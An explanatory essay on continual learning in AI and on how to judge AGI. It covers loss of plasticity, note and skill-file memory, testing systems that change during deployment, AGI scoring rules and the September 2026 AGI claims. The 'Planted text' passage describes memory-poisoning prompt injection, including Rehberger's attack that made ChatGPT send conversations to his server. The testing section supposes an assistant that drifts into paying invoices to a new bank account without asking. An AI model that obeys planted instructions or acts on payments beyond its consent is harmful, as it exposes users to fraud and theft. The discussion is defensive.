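A network can keep its old knowledge and still become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it with a long series of easy tasks. Each task was to tell apart two categories of picture drawn from a set of 1,000, so a network might first learn to tell cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The pairs don't get harder over time, so a falling score means that the network is learning less well.

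On early pairs, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. This happened with many network designs and training settings.

Inactive units are part of the explanation. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the weights change so that its input is negative for every example, the unit contributes nothing and training can no longer adjust it. As more units become inactive, the network has fewer left to learn with.

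The group, which includes the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. It replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on.

1. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the layer above.
2. At regular intervals, it selects a unit with a low contribution, but spares new units that have had little time to learn.
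3. It gives the selected unit fresh random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network's answers.

If the replacement rate is one in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units gets a new one every ten steps.

Continual backpropagation kept networks learning throughout the picture tasks. In a second experiment, a network learned 100 categories, five at a time. With ordinary training, its final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation eliminated this gap. In a third experiment, a simulated ant learning to walk with ordinary reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and by 20 million steps it failed every time. Continual backpropagation with a slight penalty on large weights largely prevented this decline. In the picture-pair experiment,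 a penalty on large weights alone was enough to keep performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. Their experiments also provide little evidence about forgetting. In the 100-category experiment, for example, the network kept training on the old categories. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He may be right, but this claim goes well beyond what the 2024 experiments tested.

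### Learning by writing notes

A system that learns through notes can save three kinds of material.

| What it writes | Example for the client | When the model uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact or preference | The financial year ends on 30 September; until March it ended on 30 June | At the start of a session, or when a search finds it |
| A skill file, with instructions for one kind of job | How to classify expense claims, including the taxi and meal rules | When a claim arrives |
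| Code | A script that finds meals over the limit with no name beside them | When the skill file says to run it |

Skill files let a system keep many instructions without filling the context window. The harness loads only a short description of each skill at the start, and the model opens the full file when the description fits the job. With 50 skills, descriptions of 100 tokens and full files of 3,000, this takes 5,000 tokens at the start of a session instead of 150,000. At Astra's list price, that is five cents per message instead of $1.50. The weak point is the description, because a model won't open a file it doesn't recognise as relevant.

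Code is the most dependable of the three for rules that a program can state exactly. The model still has to apply a written rule about meals correctly to every receipt, while a script gives the same result each time and the builder can test it. In the grid-puzzle experiments, saved programs also helped more than saved examples.

The system can write notes during a job, at the end of a session or in a scheduled review. During a review, it can also merge duplicates, replace outdated rules and move exceptions next to the rules they modify. Deleting notes the model hasn't used recently is riskier, because a note about the annual tax return may go unused for eleven months and then be the most important one in the store.

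Notes fail in several characteristic ways.

Some notes are too general to be useful, as some of GPT-6 Luna's were in the puzzle experiments. For example, "Check the client's formatting preferences carefully" doesn't tell the reader which date format the client wants. A useful note gives the rule, its scope and an example.

Written notes can go out of date. When the client raises the meal limit from £40 to £50, the system has to change every file and script that contains the old limit. Recording the date and source of each rule makes conflicts easier to resolve.

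The assistant can come to treat its own mistaken notes as facts. After one late delivery, it might write that a supplier is unreliable. In later sessions, it sees that conclusion without the thin evidence for it, and may base further conclusions on it.

**Planted text.** Suppose an invoice contains hidden text telling the assistant to save a new bank account for all future payments. If the assistant obeys, a single document affects every later session. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of attack on ChatGPT. Text on an untrusted web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it send the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked that way of stealing data, but any system that can turn what it reads into notes still risks saving planted instructions. Builders can reduce this risk by having the system record where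 each note came from and ask the user before saving an instruction found in a document.

All four problems can also affect weight updates, since a model can train on vague, outdated or malicious material. With notes, though, someone can open the file and find the line causing the problem.

### What the laboratories deploy

The leading laboratories' products learn from individual users mainly through notes. ChatGPT and Claude have memory features, and Claude and OpenAI's Codex can also use skill files, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025. Developers may use people's conversations to train a later version of a model, but that version goes to everyone.

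The programming tool Cursor has come closer to continuous weight updates. It has trained its Composer model on the results of real programming sessions, with new versions as often as every five hours. This lets the shared model improve from use, but it doesn't give each customer a model that retains their own rules.

More ambitious weight-based methods remain research projects. The work on sleep comes from Google researchers, but their published experiments use small models. In a February 2026 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that AI could get most of the way without it. His timeline is a forecast rather than a product plan, and his second point helps explain why a laboratory might keep improving context windows and notes in the meantime.

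### Testing a system that keeps changing

Safety testers normally examine a fixed version of a model before its release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that the results hold until the next update, when testers can repeat the tests. If the model changes every five hours and the tests take a day, at least four new versions will appear before the results are ready. If the model changes separately for each of a million customers, nobody can test every version.

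Even harmless training can have side effects. The slides of a *CoLLAS 2025 keynote*, from a conference on lifelong learning, quote research showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used data can weaken a model's safety training. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes a case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, warns that training during use could give a model a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or bring back behaviour that the developer had removed.

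Notes can also change a system's behaviour without changing its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore distinguish learning within a conversation, through an external store and through changed weights, and they include all three in their warning. Suppose a client often thanks her AI assistant for not bothering her with questions. The assistant saves this as a preference, and a few months later it pays an invoice into a new bank account without asking her. Nobody attacked the system, and the version tested at release might have asked.

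Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system develops as well as how it behaves at release. Before release, testers would put copies through many simulated histories, with both ordinary and hostile users, and see which lead to harmful behaviour. After release, monitoring software would try to predict how each system would develop. They acknowledge that prediction may be very difficult, because a system's answers affect what users do next, which in turn affects what the system learns.

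Simulated histories seem the more practical of the two proposals, since testers can already run them on products with memory. They can't cover everything a customer might do, but they can show whether months of ordinary praise and correction make a system less careful. For the client's assistant, a tester could copy the account after three months of work and give the copy the same requests as a new account, including an invoice with changed bank details. If only the experienced copy pays without asking, the tester can remove its notes a few at a time to find which one caused this. If the learning is in the weights, the tester can restore earlier versions to find when the behaviour began, but may not be able to tell which experience caused it.

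## Reaching a verdict: whether a missing property rules out AGI

The tests described so far measure each property separately, and a system can do well on four and badly on the fifth. To judge whether such a system is AGI, one must first decide how far its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. In practice, the dispute is mostly about lasting learning, where current systems differ most from people.

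### Adding up ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues award up to 10 points for each of their ten abilities and add up the points. These were the results in October 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
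| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the web page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the newer ones had no official score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the Hendrycks paper, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident. Because storage is worth 10 points, a model must earn more than half of them to score above 95%. The forecast therefore assumes substantial progress on lasting learning.

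Under this definition only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so a zero for any ability rules it out. The total measures progress. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as mastery of everything tested rather than the level of an ordinary graduate, and many people would also fall short of it. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

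A different kind of average makes such a gap harder to miss. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_{10})^{1/10}$$

If any score is zero, the result is zero. The table shows how GPT-5's result would change under three rules if only its storage score improved.

| Rule | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 50% |
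| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 39% | 57% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 1% | 30% |

The ordinary average barely changes when a system gains an ability it entirely lacked, while the geometric mean changes too much. Raising the storage score from 0 to 1% adds 39 points to the geometric mean, but raising it from 1% to 50% adds only 18. If one tester refused to count an assistant's notes as memory and another gave them 1 out of 100, their overall scores for the same assistant would differ by 39 points.

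Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for stricter rules like these on the grounds that general intelligence needs adequate competence in every essential ability. His measure covers a range of averages, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean does. On this measure, GPT-5's total, 58% in an earlier version, falls to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

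These figures depend on the value used to replace a score of zero, which would otherwise make the geometric mean zero. Fourati uses one-millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one-thousandth would give 31%, and one-trillionth would give 4%.

How a list divides up abilities also matters. McGrew's version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats storage and retrieval as one ability. If GPT-5's scores of 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval were combined into a single 20%, the geometric mean of the nine abilities would be 54% instead of zero. Dividing the list more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability drops from 70% to about 5%, because it got nothing for adaptation. A geometric mean is good at showing that something is missing, but its exact value means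 little when one of the scores is close to zero.

Another option is to change the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. His illustrative weights, based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, give reasoning 14%, storage 7% and speed 6%. These weights raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 64%, even though he changed them partly because equal weights treat a lack of storage too lightly.

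The odd result comes from using human data, in which almost nobody lacks lasting memory. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional and would revise them once researchers can weaken or strengthen one ability at a time in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but evaluators must still choose how to weight them, how to treat memory and how to combine the scores. It asks evaluators to disclose those choices. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a total score can also describe a set of results accurately without predicting anything else. A company choosing a bookkeeping assistant by total score would need separate evidence that higher-scoring systems had proved better at bookkeeping.

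### Ranking a system against people

Burnell and colleagues avoid a grand total. For each of their ten faculties, they propose to calculate the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. They describe three possible results:

- a system below the median person on at least one faculty, which will probably struggle with some real work;
- a system above the median on all ten, which will probably do well in many settings;
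- a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, which matches almost anyone in the sample at everything tested.

These systems are still hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would count as AGI. Requiring a machine to be above the median on everything would set a standard that most people do not meet. If people's ten scores followed a normal distribution and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten.

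Percentiles are also awkward for abilities that nearly everyone has. If 98% of adults remember the client's date rule the next day, a system that remembers it too outperforms only 2% of them, since it ties with the rest. Testers would need a harder task, such as remembering twenty rules for a month. Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that do worse than every person, so a system that retains nothing and one that retains half as much as the most forgetful person would both be at zero.

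Averaging can also hide weaknesses within a faculty. Learning has six parts on the DeepMind list. If a system were at the 90th percentile on five of them and the 5th on learning through practice, a simple average would put it at about the 76th. It would look like a good learner even though practice hardly helped it. The profile is more informative than a single total, but a judge should also ask for the results on each part of a faculty.

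### The case that AGI must keep learning

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI had not yet matched human intelligence. According to NDTV, he said most models stop learning once their training ends, can't form coherent strategies that span years, and perform inconsistently. He told Big Technology that AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, perhaps in continual learning or in memory that keeps only what is important, but he is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of AGI.

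Khoja and Hiscott also expect that closing one gap in GPT-5's scores will take a breakthrough, but they think ordinary engineering can probably close the others. They think the breakthrough is likely to be about as big as the first reasoning models in 2024, which they consider a smaller step than the invention of pre-trained transformers.

In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a reason for thinking continual learning is essential. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. No set of instructions would be good enough. In Patel's view, people are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they go.

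Patel's saxophone comparison is strongest for skills that people can't put into words. Much of a bookkeeper's work is easier to write down than saxophone playing, and a good skill file might cover most of it. Still, the grid-puzzle experiments give Patel some support. Written notes helped agents with rules they had already met but didn't measurably help with new ones. Training a small model's weights helped with both.

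In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed make a more theoretical argument, which they call the big world hypothesis. They say the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation that needs constant revision. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because he thinks all learning is continual. He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

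*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* examines a setting in which building a larger model doesn't escape this argument. The agent is part of the environment, so the environment limits it whatever its capacity. An assistant in a client's firm is in a similar position. Suppliers change their prices in response to its orders, and staff change their habits because of its reports, so even a perfect model of the firm on Monday would be slightly wrong by Friday.

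This is a good argument that a system has to keep adapting, but it doesn't show that the adaptation has to happen in the weights. An assistant that records the new prices has adapted to them. Sutton's side can reply that the context window is also far smaller than the world, and that an agent has to compress years of experience into something it can use at once. We would need experiments to find out whether notes can do that well enough.

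Patel does not go as far as Sutton. Introducing his interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that Sutton's position, as he understands it, is that language models can't learn on the job, so AGI will need a new architecture however large the models become. Patel argued instead that language models might serve as the foundation for learning on the job.

### The case that notes and long context are enough

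Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He told Musser that a system's generality is separate from its level of intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He considers early language models general, even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

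The distinction is useful because a system with a poor memory might be general at a low level, just as a forgetful person still has many abilities. But the argument works best for requests that fit within a conversation. People also ask one another to do things like "Run my accounts for a year and get better at it", which an early language model couldn't do at any level. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher in the article, objects for a different reason. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, instead of needing the whole internet.

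A less sweeping version of the argument relies on in-context learning. In an interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, Dario Amodei pointed out that models already learn within the context and suggested that developers might train them specifically to do this better. If the context could hold everything relevant from a year's work, a model might not need to learn in any other way. This isn't yet possible because models lose accuracy and detail in long contexts.

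People with amnesia provide another argument that a machine could have general intelligence without lasting memory. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, and few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence.

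One answer is that an IQ test takes only a couple of hours, so it hardly measures what Molaison had lost. On a separate memory scale, where the average is 100, he scored 67. Most AI benchmarks also hardly measure this kind of memory, since a system can pass them without remembering anything from the day before. Molaison had also learned normally for 27 years and could still acquire some physical skills through practice, yet he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. His case shows that someone can reason well without forming new memories of events, but not that such a person matches healthy adults across the range of cognitive abilities, which is what most definitions of AGI require.

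### What longer tasks and paid projects show

Systems with fixed weights can already do a lot of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The tasks are largely in software, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a full working month, about 167 hours, in roughly nine and a half months.

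The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026.

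Nobody updated the models' weights during these tasks. Context and notes are evidently enough, at least some of the time, for a system to complete a self-contained job lasting a day or more, so weight updates are not necessary for every substantial job.

The results reveal less about jobs that reward experience, because the people in the comparison are new to the work too. A freelancer who takes on a new client's project knows only the brief and the files. In 2025, METR researchers found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a handful of problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an experienced insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The bookkeeper in her sixth month is an insider, so a test based on newcomers' times doesn't compare an assistant with her.

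Training also produced much of the improvement. Between October 2025 and November 2026, developers released several generations of models, each with new weights, so progress across generations doesn't show that a model can improve on the job without developers retraining it.

The failures on the remaining 59% of projects might have nothing to do with learning. To find out, a tester could give a system and several freelancers twenty projects in a row from the same client, with her comments after each one. If the freelancers increasingly outperformed the system over the series, its lack of lasting learning would be a likely cause. If they performed about as well as the system throughout, its notes would be enough for that kind of work.

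### What the gap means under each definition

Whether a lack of lasting learning rules out AGI depends on the definition, and often on whether notes can fill the gap.

| Definition | System that keeps nothing between sessions | System that keeps useful notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | Not AGI if the tester disables the notes as an external tool; otherwise it needs full marks with them |
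| Burnell and colleagues | A serious weakness, though there is no pass mark | Depends on how it compares with people who have the same tools |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Not AGI if some human skills take longer than one session to learn | Could be AGI if it learns those skills as efficiently as people |
| *Levels of AGI* | Could be AGI if it can learn new skills and most tasks fit in one session | Could be AGI |
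| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI if most valuable work depends on experience in the job | Could be AGI if its notes replace that experience |
| Agüera y Arcas | AGI | AGI |

Only the Hendrycks definition could make the physical location of the memory decisive. Under most of the others, the judge has to find out what the system fails to do because its weights don't update, since the absence of updates is not enough for a verdict.

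Testing the client's bookkeeping assistant for months with its notes switched on is more informative than arguing about its architecture. If it ends the trial as useful as an experienced bookkeeper, its fixed weights are no reason to deny that it can learn the job. An assistant that still needs the same corrections as in the first week hasn't learned the job, even if it has a long context window.

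### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

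Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as his third such announcement. In March he was responding to a test set by the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked when an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that AI could do it now, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever (Fortune, 2026). His September post didn't mention this test, and an analyst told Roytburg that Astra's ability to pass it was hypothetical until such a company appeared.

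Neither man named a definition in September, so his own company's definition may be the fairest test of Brockman's claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. GPT-6 Astra scores about 21% in Anthropic's table of Remote Labor Index results, which means its work fell short of a professional's on roughly four projects in five. That is far from "most", although the index covers only remote freelance work and Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI.

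Astra also can't keep learning after its launch, because its weights stay fixed in use. *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) reports that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was missing many important things, including the ability to "continuously learn" after its launch. Better notes and context management may have made this matter less, but Brockman doesn't make that case in his published remarks.

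The AGI Society compared the evidence on Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game to robots making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra scored well in several areas, including 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of computer use. For other proposed tests, nobody had evaluated Astra directly. The Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it.

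The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected both claims. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI-3 did not prove it was AGI, and that the key unknown was how robust its abilities were. He expected many failures on open-ended work. Before Astra, he had made a similar argument with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accusing those who say AGI is already here of confusing benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. After Huang's post, Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

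Marcus also has a stake, a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI can do ten tasks by the end of 2027. Under the terms the AGI Society describes, success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them. The tasks include following a new film and laughing at the right moments, learning a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Very few adults could write such a screenplay, so failing that task would not show that a system is less general than a person. None of the ten tasks requires a system to remember anything for months, so a system could win the bet for Brundage and still have no lasting memory.

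Some of the other evidence against Astra was weak too. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". In his own test, an AI needed three hours of supervision to move his playlists from one music service to another, but he was using GPT-5.6, the previous model.

The market research firm Forrester agreed with Huang's conclusion but not his reasons. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria the firm had published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Writing the criteria down in advance is good practice. Forrester concedes that Astra's learning "dies with the run" but counts learning within a session as enough. The first of its four stages also requires a system to carry out related tasks over days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions. However, the system only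 has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, so it could meet that standard without being general by most definitions.

Yann LeCun would drop the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we can't imagine the problems we are unable to solve. In an online exchange with Hassabis in December 2025, he supported this with a calculation. With *n* inputs that are each on or off, there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it has at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ possible settings. The rules outnumber the settings once there are 52 inputs, and the optic nerve has about a million fibres. A brain can therefore carry out only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules.

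Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can do everything, but a brain can in principle learn an enormous variety of things, given enough time and memory. LeCun and Hassabis can both be right. LeCun's calculation rules out absolute generality, which Chollet also doubts, but most definitions of AGI avoid the problem by using people as the standard. By that standard, a machine doesn't fail for lacking an ability that people also lack, but it may fail for lacking one that nearly everyone has, such as remembering next month what a client said today.
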